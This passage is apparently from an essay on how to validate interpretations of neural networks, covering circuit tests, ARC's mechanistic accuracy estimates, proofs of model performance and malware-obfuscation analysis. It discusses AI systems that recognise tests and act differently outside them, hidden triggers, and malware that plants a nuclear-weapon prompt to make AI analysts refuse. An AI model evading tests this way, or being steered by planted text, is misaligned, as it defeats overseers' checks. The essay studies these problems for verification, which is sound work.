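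- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to the circuit.

Equivalence is harder to achieve than a high faithfulness score. If the model favors the right name by 4.00 points on every sentence and the circuit by 3.99, the circuit has nearly perfect faithfulness but never outperforms the model, so it fails the equivalence test.

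| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into a model by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing a test means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, and a circuit is more likely to pass when there is less data. The independence test helps rule out some rival explanations. If the rest of the model contained a second, entirely separate circuit for the task, the rest of the model would probably keep performing well on the same inputs as before, and the first circuit would fail the test. But none of the tests can distinguish between two interpretations of the same circuit, because they don't use the interpretation.

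He and colleagues address a different source of error. Researchers often search through many circuits and report the one that scores best on a batch of prompts, but some circuits will score well by luck. When every candidate's true success rate was at least half a percentage point below the required level, this practice still produced a false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

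One method is to keep testing until the evidence is strong enough to limit false claims to 5 percent. Suppose the claim is that swapping certain heads works more than 90 percent of the time, and every swap so far has worked. Each success is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely if the true rate is 100 percent as if it is 90 percent. After 29 successes in a row, these ratios multiply to more than 20, which is enough to confirm the claim if there is only one candidate. The full method also adjusts for the number of candidates. On seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims, the quickest after 32 interventions.

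Each of these claims was that some group of at most a given size is enough, so one example could prove it. Showing that no smaller group is enough requires ruling out every smaller group. Ruling out all pairs of heads took the researchers 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Even then, another group of the same size might also be enough.

### Random networks as a control

In their later paper on dead salmons, Meloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. They apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculate

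p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. A single match raises p to 0.095, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

One test compared probes on the language model BERT with probes on random versions of it. Probes are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions, although their advantage grew in the later layers. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers did significantly better. Probes on random networks can classify reviews well because these networks scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still learn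 to detect "terrible".

Meloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. A method can pass and still choose the wrong explanation of the trained network.

### Systems whose answer is known

Researchers can also try their methods on a system people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this for neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, and treated it as if it were a brain.

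Researchers disabled a processor's transistors one at a time to see whether it could still run three video games. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while losing any one of another 1,560 made all three games fail. Some of the others stopped only one game. Each transistor plays a small part in general operations such as adding numbers, and the games happened to rely on different ones, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the processor had transistors for *Donkey Kong*. Recordings of the transistors' activity could also mislead, because some closely tracked the screen's brightness without having any direct role in it.

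This is a severe test, because much of what distinguishes one game from another is in its program, which the researchers didn't examine. In Olah's comparison, the processor corresponds to a network's architecture and the program to its weights, which interpretability researchers can read. But the mistake about *Donkey Kong* is easy to repeat with a network. If silencing a head makes only one of three tasks fail, that is good evidence that the task needs the head, but much weaker evidence that the head is for that task.

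Researchers can build transformers whose mechanisms are known in advance using Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into network weights. The two hand-built circuits that passed all three statistical tests came from Tracr. A method that fails on such a network has a serious problem, provided that researchers grade it correctly. Earlier studies of Miller and colleagues' compiled example graded methods incorrectly. Success is weaker evidence about language models, because Tracr keeps each variable in its own space and training doesn't. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, which is closer to real conditions.

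### Whether there has to be one answer

Software analysts routinely face non-identifiability, because different source code can compile to the same binary. They seldom care which version the programmer wrote, since every version does the same thing on every input.

That last fact makes the ambiguity harmless, but it usually doesn't hold for networks. Researchers know only that rival circuits agree on the inputs and interventions tried so far, and the circuits may disagree on others.

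Méloux and colleagues present both sides of the argument over whether an explanation must be unique. A pragmatist can say that an explanation only has to predict and control the network, and that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Those who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria than the current ones. Choosing the simplest candidate isn't enough, since the correct circuit may have an extra neuron.

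In the dead-salmon paper, Meloux and colleagues take the pragmatic view that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But once someone has fixed the questions an explanation must answer, the form it may take and how to measure its errors, they hold that which explanation is best becomes a matter of fact. If several tie, the researcher should report that uncertainty.

This seems the right approach, as long as the questions include everything the user plans to do. Any of the 45,543 interpretations is acceptable to someone who only wants XOR computed correctly, but not to someone who wants to change the network so that it also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Silencing the neuron for "both" makes that change if the network combines "at least one" with "not both", but there is no such neuron if the network checks for "only the first" and "only the second".

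## Full accounts of very small networks, and proofs

A researcher who can't list every rival explanation can still test the ones that remain more strictly. The strictest tests use an explanation to work out how often the network is right, without running the network and counting its correct answers. Some researchers accept a well-founded estimate of that accuracy, and others want a proof.

### Explanations that produce a number

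*AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published during the argument between the ambitious and pragmatic camps. ARC is the theoretical group behind the definition of full understanding that Gao mentions. In ARC's view, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training reduced, though for these networks ARC mostly estimates accuracy. The estimate must follow deductively from the weights. Running the network on 1,000 inputs and counting the right answers doesn't qualify, even if the result is close.

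The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) offers a working rule, which is never to assume that behavior you haven't seen looks like behavior you have. In the example it gives, each whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

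Suppose we check 1,000 of 2^30 numbers and find 530 even and 470 odd. Sampling estimates the difference between the even and odd shares as 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimate could start at 0, based on an argument that even and odd should balance, and then correct only for the numbers we checked, which gives 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006. The unchecked numbers add nothing because we have no reason to think they are more often even. If the balancing argument is wrong, the estimate may be terrible. ARC is betting that any such failure has a reason, which someone could find and add to the estimate.

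This would be a strange way to treat evidence in most settings, but ARC is worried about catastrophic failures that testing can miss. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) want to train AI systems to lower the probability of a catastrophic output. If a system produces no such output in n samples, its failure rate could still be about 3/n, and a system that recognizes tests may behave differently outside them.

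One of the two ways ARC scores a mechanistic estimate is to compare its squared error with that of sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some mechanistic method always does at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

The other is surprise accounting, which counts coincidences in bits. The total includes the surprise from each check the explanation relies on that could easily have come out differently, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once we have the explanation. Someone with no explanation would expect each answer to be a coin flip, so every right answer adds one bit, and 1,000 right answers add 1,000 bits. ARC speaks of full understanding when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that selected the network. For example, if only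 one in 2^40 random settings of the weights would work as well, training supplied 40 bits.

### A network with ten weights

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time, then score each position in the list. The position of the second-largest number should get the highest score. In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The network for lists of two has two neurons and 10 weights, and it is wrong on about one in 13,000 lists.

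ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. Call the two numbers x and y.

1. After reading x, the neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).
2. After reading y, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y).
3. The score of the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score of the second position is the reverse.

For the list 3, 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 0 and 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the 1.

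The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. Suppose, with invented weights, that for positive x the neurons' final values are ReLU(y − 0.5x) and ReLU(1.5x − y). Let D be the second value minus the first. The network picks the second position when D is positive, so D should be positive exactly when x is larger than y.

| Value of y | Neurons above zero | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
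| Below 0.5x | Second | 1.5x − y | Always positive, which is right |
| Between 0.5x and 1.5x | Both | 2x − 2y | Positive exactly when x is larger |
| Above 1.5x | First | 0.5x − y | Always negative, which is right |

Negative x gives three more regions, so six short formulas cover every possible pair of numbers. The coefficients of x and y differ in the four outer regions, but this does no harm because the difference is in a safe direction. In the two middle regions the coefficients have to match, and in the trained network they do, to about one part in 2,048 (2^11).

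We can get the error rate from that mismatch. If D is proportional to (1 + 1/2,048)x − y, the network is wrong when y lies between x and x + x/2,048. On a graph of y against x, those cases form a thin wedge along the diagonal. There is one wedge for positive numbers and one for negative, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. ARC draws both numbers from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction from the center of the graph equally likely. The error rate is therefore the wedges' total angle divided by a full circle:

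(1/2,048) / 2π = 1/12,868

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise adds up like this:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
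| That the coefficients match to one part in 2^11 in each of the two middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

After these checks, the accuracy is hardly surprising. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches what training put in, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal. ARC is "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding. The comparison is less certain than the arithmetic, because ARC argues for the amount training put in without measuring it.

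### Thirty-two weights, and 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. ARC didn't consider a region-by-region check adequate here, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar cases together. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC says it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than before. The analysis also let researchers hand-build an improved version that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

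The network for lists of ten numbers has 16 neurons, 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Checking regions one by one is infeasible because each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 patterns, although many may never occur.

ARC looked for meaningful quantities inside the network instead, and found several. Suppose the network has read 2, 5, 3, 4 so far:

| Neuron | What it approximately holds | Value |
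|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The maximum so far, minus the latest number | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number before the latest (the 3) | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number before that (the 5) | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Each maximum also counts 0 as a candidate, which matters only when all the other numbers are negative. Leaving out the 3 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the 5 lowers it to 4, so 5 is the largest number and 4 is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 percent of the time.

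By the standards of most circuit research, this would be a good result. The neurons have clear functions that can be explained by their weights, and a working hand-built version uses the same trick. ARC still says it doesn't understand the network. The hand-built version has six more neurons than the trained one, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to anything in it. Most of the other 11 trained neurons have dense connections. The descriptions in the table are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how the errors build up, so the account doesn't yield 95.3 or a close enough estimate.

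ARC therefore set the challenge of estimating this network's accuracy mechanistically as well as sampling can with the same amount of computing. One run takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take just under 3 million, and they give the accuracy with a typical error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method with the same budget has to do at least that well on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that one lucky guess isn't enough.

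Readers soon took up the challenge. One found a formula that accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the activity of four neurons (R² = 0.992), using the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. On some subsets, R² was nearer 0.95. The same reader called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, having only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern and not yet looked at ten of the neurons. That seems right, because the formula describes activity the reader had recorded, and a good fit to four neurons doesn't give an error rate for the network. When two numbers are close, the network's answer could easily depend on the variation the formula misses.

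Another reader, Martin Keane, found that once we know which neurons are on at each step, the calculation reduces to ordinary linear algebra. He also wrote that there was definitely more going on than he understood. A commenter asked whether he could use the argument to estimate accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had announced no solution by November 2026. In June, its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". Language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so ARC regards understanding these networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

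### Wide networks that nobody has trained

ARC has done much better with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes one particular network with randomly chosen weights and estimates its average output over random inputs without running any of them through it.

The method passes statistics through the network instead of inputs. Suppose two neurons each receive a normally distributed signal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, so each neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If a neuron in the next layer has weights of 0.5 and −0.8 on these outputs, its average input is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.40, or −0.12. To continue, the method also has to track how much that input varies and how the neurons vary together. After the first layer the distributions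 are no longer exactly normal, so the method can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distributions depart from normal. Tracking more of them gives a better answer but takes more computation.

For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, they fell behind sampling at the highest order tested. Wu and colleagues also proved that, at any fixed depth, their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. (The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, while the experiments mostly used ReLU.)

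The results on rare events matter most for safety. In one test on a four-layer network, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30 percent, using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling 5,695 times would have a 99 percent chance of missing such an event entirely, and the usual rule for events that never appear in a sample would only put its probability below about 1 in 1,900.

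None of this covers a trained network. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, training was slightly less efficient than usual, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result for random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. The inputs also came from a known formula, unlike the questions people send to a language model.

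Depth is a difficulty even with random weights. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (layers / width)^K, where K is the highest order tracked. A contest that ARC ran with the platform AIcrowd in 2026 gave this idea a useful test, because contestants could use any method:

| Setting | Layers / width | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' main experiment | 4 / 256 = 0.016 | Propagating statistics |
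| Contest, phase 1 | 32 / 256 = 0.125 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Contest, phase 2 | 16 / 1,024 = 0.016 | Propagating statistics, by one contestant's measurements |

The phase 1 result comes from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, which announced the change to wider, shallower networks. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey, the gain from ARC's third-order method shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo measured a 200-fold advantage over pure sampling in phase 2, using code that Anthropic's Claude wrote under 504aldo's direction. The pattern fits the conjecture well, but it rests on only three settings.

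ARC had also hoped to replace its informal notion of "mechanistic" with a formal test. Sampling's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, so the sum of its errors over n = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, so that its errors add up to a finite total. Researchers, or AI systems, could then have searched for methods with that property. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a version of the conjecture and that ARC had verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean. The main conjecture is therefore very likely false. The matching sampling principle survives, but "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. A skeptic can fairly object that a standard of rigor shouldn't rest on a term that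 researchers apply by judgment.

Nobody is close to a full account or proof of this kind for a language model. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but nobody can deduce that rate from how the model works. The director thinks good explanations very likely exist in principle, but puts the chance that finding them is feasible below 50%.

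Even if ARC succeeds, its work might not help people understand a network. ARC wants an algorithm that produces estimates automatically, and it describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

### Proofs of accuracy

A mechanistic estimate may be wrong, since it depends on assumptions such as the balance between even and odd. A proof removes that risk. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed turning an interpretation into a proof that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. The paper worked with small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list.

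If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism, which is that the attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies what it attends to. A proof based on how much more weight the head gives one number than another has to check only 64 × 64, or 4,096, ordered pairs, but it also needs an argument that covers every list built from those pairs.

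A shorter proof therefore indicates more understanding, and the accuracy a proof guarantees indicates how faithful that understanding is. A proof that takes a few thousand steps and guarantees 90 percent accuracy reflects more understanding than one that takes 16.8 million steps and guarantees 99.9 percent. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful interpretations gave better guarantees.

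This partly answers the objection that a proof can hold without giving insight. Proofs like that exist, such as the 16.8 million runs, but they are usually long. The answer works less well when a proof is short because of some mathematical convenience, or when software finds a short proof that nobody can follow.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) used a similar test to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, with a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input. The explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee. The threefold speedup is modest, but a vague explanation can't produce one.

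Gross and colleagues identify small leftover errors as the main obstacle. Suppose an interpretation describes the weights well but leaves 100 discrepancies, each moving the final score up or down by 0.1. If the directions are unrelated, the discrepancies will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about 1. A proof has to allow for the case where they all point the same way and add up to 10. If the right answer leads by 3 points, the interpretation is good enough in practice, but the proof fails. ARC's estimates avoid this problem by assuming that such errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so they come with no guarantee.

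### Axioms, and circuits certified over a region

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) took another idea from program analysis in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. Abstract interpretation analyzes a program through a simplified version of it, for example by tracking only whether each number is positive or negative, and requires the two versions to correspond at every step. Palumbo and colleagues wrote axioms that ask the same of an explanation of a network. They come down to two kinds of check:

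- Equivalence: translate the network's activations after each step into the explanation's terms. They should match what the explanation gives at that point.
- Replaceability: substitute the explanation's result for the network's own at each step. The final answer should stay the same.

They applied the axioms to the known account of modular addition and to a new transformer that determines whether a logical formula can be true. A typical formula is "(A or B) and (not A or B)", which is true whenever B is. In their account, the first part of the network splits the formula into its clauses, and the second checks the possible combinations of true and false for the variables.

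Passing the axioms is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the axioms cover every step. But they allow a stated amount of error, which researchers estimate on a set of examples, so passing is weaker evidence than a proof about every input.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers proofs for circuits in image-recognition networks. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region, such as all the images that differ only slightly from a given photograph in each pixel. A simple verifier calculates the range of values each neuron can take. The neuron from the start of this comparison had weights of 0.5 and −0.8, inputs of 2 and 1, and an output of 0.2. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the sum can vary by up to 0.05 + 0.08, so it stays between 0.07 and 0.33. Because the sum is always positive, ReLU doesn't change it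 anywhere in the region. Repeating this layer by layer can show that a circuit and the whole network agree on every input in the region.

Circuits that matched the network on sampled images failed when those images were changed slightly. This is a serious warning about ordinary circuit tests, because the changed images are not a new kind of input. The paper also certifies circuits against a range of replacement values for the parts outside them. This helps with the choice between zero and mean ablation, since the result no longer depends on a single value.

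The guarantee holds only inside the region, though. A proof about slightly altered versions of one photograph doesn't extend to another photograph of the same object. It is less clear which regions would be useful for language models, because there is no text halfway between "Quill" and "Moss".

### The kernel whose binary matches its source

Software has at least one much larger example, the operating system kernel seL4. A kernel is the central program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Researchers first proved that seL4's C source code follows a precise specification of what the kernel should do. That proof did not rule out mistakes introduced by the compiler.

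Sewell, Myreen and Klein closed most of that gap in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013). They converted the binary and the source into a common mathematical form, then used automatic solvers to prove, function by function, that the binary does only what the source allows. The proof covered about 9,500 lines of C, compiled with some optimization by the standard compiler GCC, which they did not modify. They left out the hand-written assembly and the instructions that control hardware directly.

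Matching decompilation requires identical instructions, but here any instructions with the right effect were acceptable. The result holds for every input the proof covers, which makes it about as strong as a claim about a binary can be.

Even so, we learn what the kernel is for from the specification, not from the match between source and binary. For the bank's four instructions, the specification would be "flag every account holding less than 100".

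Finding the largest number and modular addition both have exact specifications, but most of what a language model does has none. Nobody can write down exactly which answers count as helpful or honest, so a proof about a language model would have to concern something narrower, such as whether two attention heads complete repeated names in a defined set of texts.

### Whether these methods can grow

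The proof about seL4's source code took roughly 20 person-years, including the time the team spent building tools. Labor is becoming less of an obstacle, since AI systems can now produce difficult proofs, including the one that ended ARC's conjecture. Hilton and colleagues regret having spent about a person-year on a formal problem that AI was likely to solve soon.

However, more capable provers can't shorten a proof that has to be long. If a network contains a million unrelated facts, any account that guarantees the network's accuracy on all of them must include them in some form. The small leftover errors also get worse with size, because they accumulate over more steps in a deeper network.

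Finding the circuit can also be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyzed many versions of this problem for simple networks and showed that many are intractable, meaning that, under standard assumptions, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Several remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

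Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behavior can be very hard. A network with 60 components has 2^60 possible circuits, about 10^18, and in the worst case no known method does much better than searching them all. It is easier to find a circuit from which no single part can be removed without losing the behavior. This can be done by deleting parts one at a time and starting over after each success, which takes at most 1,830 tests. The resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one, and it might still reproduce the behavior if two parts were removed together.

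Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less ambitious questions are tractable and still useful. Their results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Similarly, no method can decide in general whether a program meets its specification, but the seL4 team made a proof feasible for its kernel by writing it with the proof in mind and keeping it small.

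## When the code or the network was built to hide what it does

Unlike the seL4 team, malware authors want their programs to be hard to check, and they often write them to do nothing suspicious while an analyst is watching. A clean test is therefore much weaker evidence that a program is harmless.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a file is malicious, and that ordinary malware would do visible harm in nine sandbox runs out of ten. If she runs the file and sees no harm, the chance falls to about 1.1 percent. But if malware of this type detects most sandboxes and does visible harm in only 5 percent of runs, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9.5 percent. If it detects every sandbox and never does visible harm in one, the chance stays at 10 percent however often she repeats the run.

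The 3/n rule for clean test records fails too, because a hostile author can make sure that the test inputs don't resemble the inputs that trigger the hidden behavior. Anyone who calls such a program harmless therefore has to explain the code that didn't run during testing.

### Packing, opaque predicates and virtualization

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores the original code in memory when the program runs. The file on disk then contains little that a disassembler can read. But a processor can't run compressed or encrypted instructions, so the real code has to appear in memory at some point. An analyst can often let the program unpack itself, pause it and copy the code from memory.

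An opaque predicate is a condition that looks as if it could go either way but always has the same result. One common example tests whether 7y² − 1 equals x², which is never true when x and y are whole numbers. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, while 7y² − 1 leaves 3 if y is even and 2 if y is odd. The program therefore never takes the "equal" branch, and its author can fill that branch with junk to waste analysts' time. *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes* (David, Bardin and Marion, 2016) found 420 opaque predicates in a test of 32 packers.

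One packer, ASPack, uses the opposite decoy, making a live branch look dead. It sets a value to 0 and then tests it, so one branch seems never to run. But the program later changes that 0 to a 1 in its own code, and takes that branch the next time it reaches the test.

Virtualization translates a program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. The program is now stored as data, so a disassembler shows only the interpreter, which would look much the same whatever the program did. In Olah's comparison, a laboratory's code for running a language model is also only an interpreter.

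### Where analysts get stuck

For *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (2024), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 24 malware analysts from 15 companies, most with more than seven years of experience. Nine analysts named obfuscation as the hardest kind of evasion to deal with. Six named anti-disassembly, which arranges bytes so that a disassembler misreads them, as in the md15 puzzle. Three named defenses against debuggers, and two named sandbox evasion.

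Of 45 papers on countermeasures that Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed, 19 dealt with sandbox evasion, 19 with obfuscation, and two with anti-disassembly. Analysts still find obfuscation hardest, so some of the methods in those 19 papers may not be reaching the people who need them.

Sandbox evasion troubles experts less because they can force the malware past its checks. Fifteen of them run the sample until it stops, find the check that stopped it, and work out what value would pass it. Then they set that value in a debugger and let the program run to the next check. One analyst said that changing a 0 to a 1 sometimes gives him "a whole new branch". Five analysts prefer to start the program partway through, after the checks, although they may have to make up the data that the skipped code would have supplied.

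These methods resemble activation patching and have the same weakness, since a forced run can reach a state that no real run would. Yong Wong and colleagues suggest that symbolic execution could help. It treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead down a chosen path, so it stays with states that the program could reach. But it can't produce code that isn't on the machine, and some malware downloads its later stages from the attacker's server. One analyst warned that these stages might take four days to arrive.

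### Checking the cleaned-up code

An analyst who removes obfuscation has to make sure she hasn't also removed part of the program. To decide whether a branch is dead, David and colleagues turn the last few instructions before it into equations and use a solver to check whether any values would make the program take that branch. They tested this method on 10,739 conditions, and knew which were opaque.

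| Instructions considered | Opaque predicates missed (of 5,556) | Genuine conditions wrongly called opaque (of 5,183) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 995 | 196 |
| 16 | 0 | 372 |
| 50 | 12 | 725 |

When the solver answers "no", it has proved that the equations have no solution, but the equations may not cover every way of reaching the branch. David and colleagues built them from recorded runs. If a recorded run had already passed a check that x was below 5, a later test for x above 10 must fail in that run, though it could succeed in another. Looking further back adds more of these checks to the equations, which probably explains why the false alarms increase.

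The method was still very useful on X-Tunnel, malware that a hacking group with suspected links to Russian intelligence used to reach computers that had no internet connection. An early, unobfuscated sample had about 232,000 instructions, and an obfuscated one, apparently created a week later, had 505,000. David and colleagues marked nearly half of the obfuscated sample's instructions as dead or as serving only the opaque predicates, which left 279,000. But they estimated that they had wrongly called about 3,000 of the sample's 34,505 conditions opaque, so deleting the code behind those conditions would have removed live code. They also left their original question, whether the obfuscated samples could do anything new, for later work.

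A solver can also check a simplification directly. Obfuscators sometimes replace x + y with

(x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y)

where XOR and AND compare the numbers' binary digits. For 6 and 3, this gives 5 + 2 × 2, or 9. The analyst asks the solver for any two 32-bit numbers on which the original and the simplified version disagree. If the solver proves that there are none, she can replace one with the other for all 2^64 pairs.

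Solvers often can't finish on larger pieces of code, so analysts fall back on paired execution, running the original and the cleaned-up version on the same inputs and comparing the results. This works well for common mistakes but badly for hidden triggers. Suppose the original does something extra when a 32-bit input equals one particular number, and the cleaned-up version has lost that branch. A million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that number. A solver would find it quickly if the code compares the input with the number itself, but would probably fail if the code compares a hash of the input with a stored hash, as Jane Street's network did.

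### Measuring how well code is hidden

Since the late 1990s, researchers have commonly rated obfuscation by its potency (how much more complex it makes the code), resilience against automatic tools, stealth and overhead. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, finds the definitions of the first three unsatisfactory. Adding obvious junk code raises most measures of complexity without confusing anybody. Resilience depends partly on how long it takes to write a tool that undoes the obfuscation, but once someone publishes such a tool, others don't need to write their own.

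De Sutter also objects that the old criteria ignore the attacker's goal. Someone trying to extract a secret key from a program may not need to understand the algorithm around it. He proposes eight criteria instead: relevance, effectiveness, robustness, concealment, stubbornness, sensitivity, predictability and cost. His point about goals applies to analysts too, because their claim to have "defeated" an obfuscation means little until they say which question they can now answer.

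Language models have made some obfuscation easier to undo. For *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025), researchers at a software protection company obfuscated one short function in several ways and gave the results to commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed the opaque predicates without help. GPT-4o misread a condition that depended on x(x − 1) being even, which it always is, and treated a dead branch as one that could run. No model recovered the function when the researchers combined three techniques.

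*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested models on a far larger collection, made by obfuscating 2,092 programs in many ways. Under severe obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9 percent for preserving a program's meaning, compared with 58.3 percent for a model trained specifically for deobfuscation. These scores measure similarity rather than the share of programs reconstructed correctly, so a reconstruction with one wrong branch could score well.

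Both studies used models that are now old. Current models would probably do much better, but their output would still need a solver check or paired execution.

Malware authors have also begun trying to disrupt AI analysis. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that a hacking group put text about a nuclear weapon into a malicious script, presumably to make the model refuse to continue. A refusal or an empty report from an AI agent is therefore no evidence that a file is harmless.

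### Gauss

In 2012, the security company Kaspersky announced the discovery of Gauss, apparently government-made malware that was spreading in the Middle East. One module, named Godel, carried an encrypted payload on infected USB sticks. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, which Kaspersky's researchers wrote, describes exactly how the module tries to unlock it:

1. List the folders in the computer's Path setting, which tells Windows where to look for programs. Add any folder in Program Files whose name begins with a character that comes after "z" in the computer's character table, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
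2. Join the names in every possible pair, and add 16 fixed bytes to each pair.
3. Apply the MD5 hash to the result, then apply it to its own output 10,000 times.
4. Compare the final hash with a stored value, and stop if no pair matches.
5. If a pair matches, repeat the hashing with 16 different fixed bytes to produce the decryption key, then decrypt the payload and run it.

The analysts understood this routine well enough to publish test values for anyone reimplementing it, but they couldn't say what the payload did. They could infer that the target had a program with an unusual name, and that the encrypted section was big enough to hold an attack on industrial equipment like the one in Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

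Forcing execution past step 4 doesn't help, because the program then decrypts the payload with the wrong key and produces nonsense. De Sutter says that attackers who control the machine can always succeed with enough time and resources. But here the one piece of information needed to decrypt the payload existed only on the target's computer, and the analysts had only the program.

The cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *on gauss* (2012) suggests that Gauss's designers had learned from Stuxnet, whose code was unprotected, so researchers soon found out what equipment it targeted. Green expected researchers to break Gauss's encryption by searching through possible folder names, perhaps with luck, rather than by finding a weakness in the ciphers.

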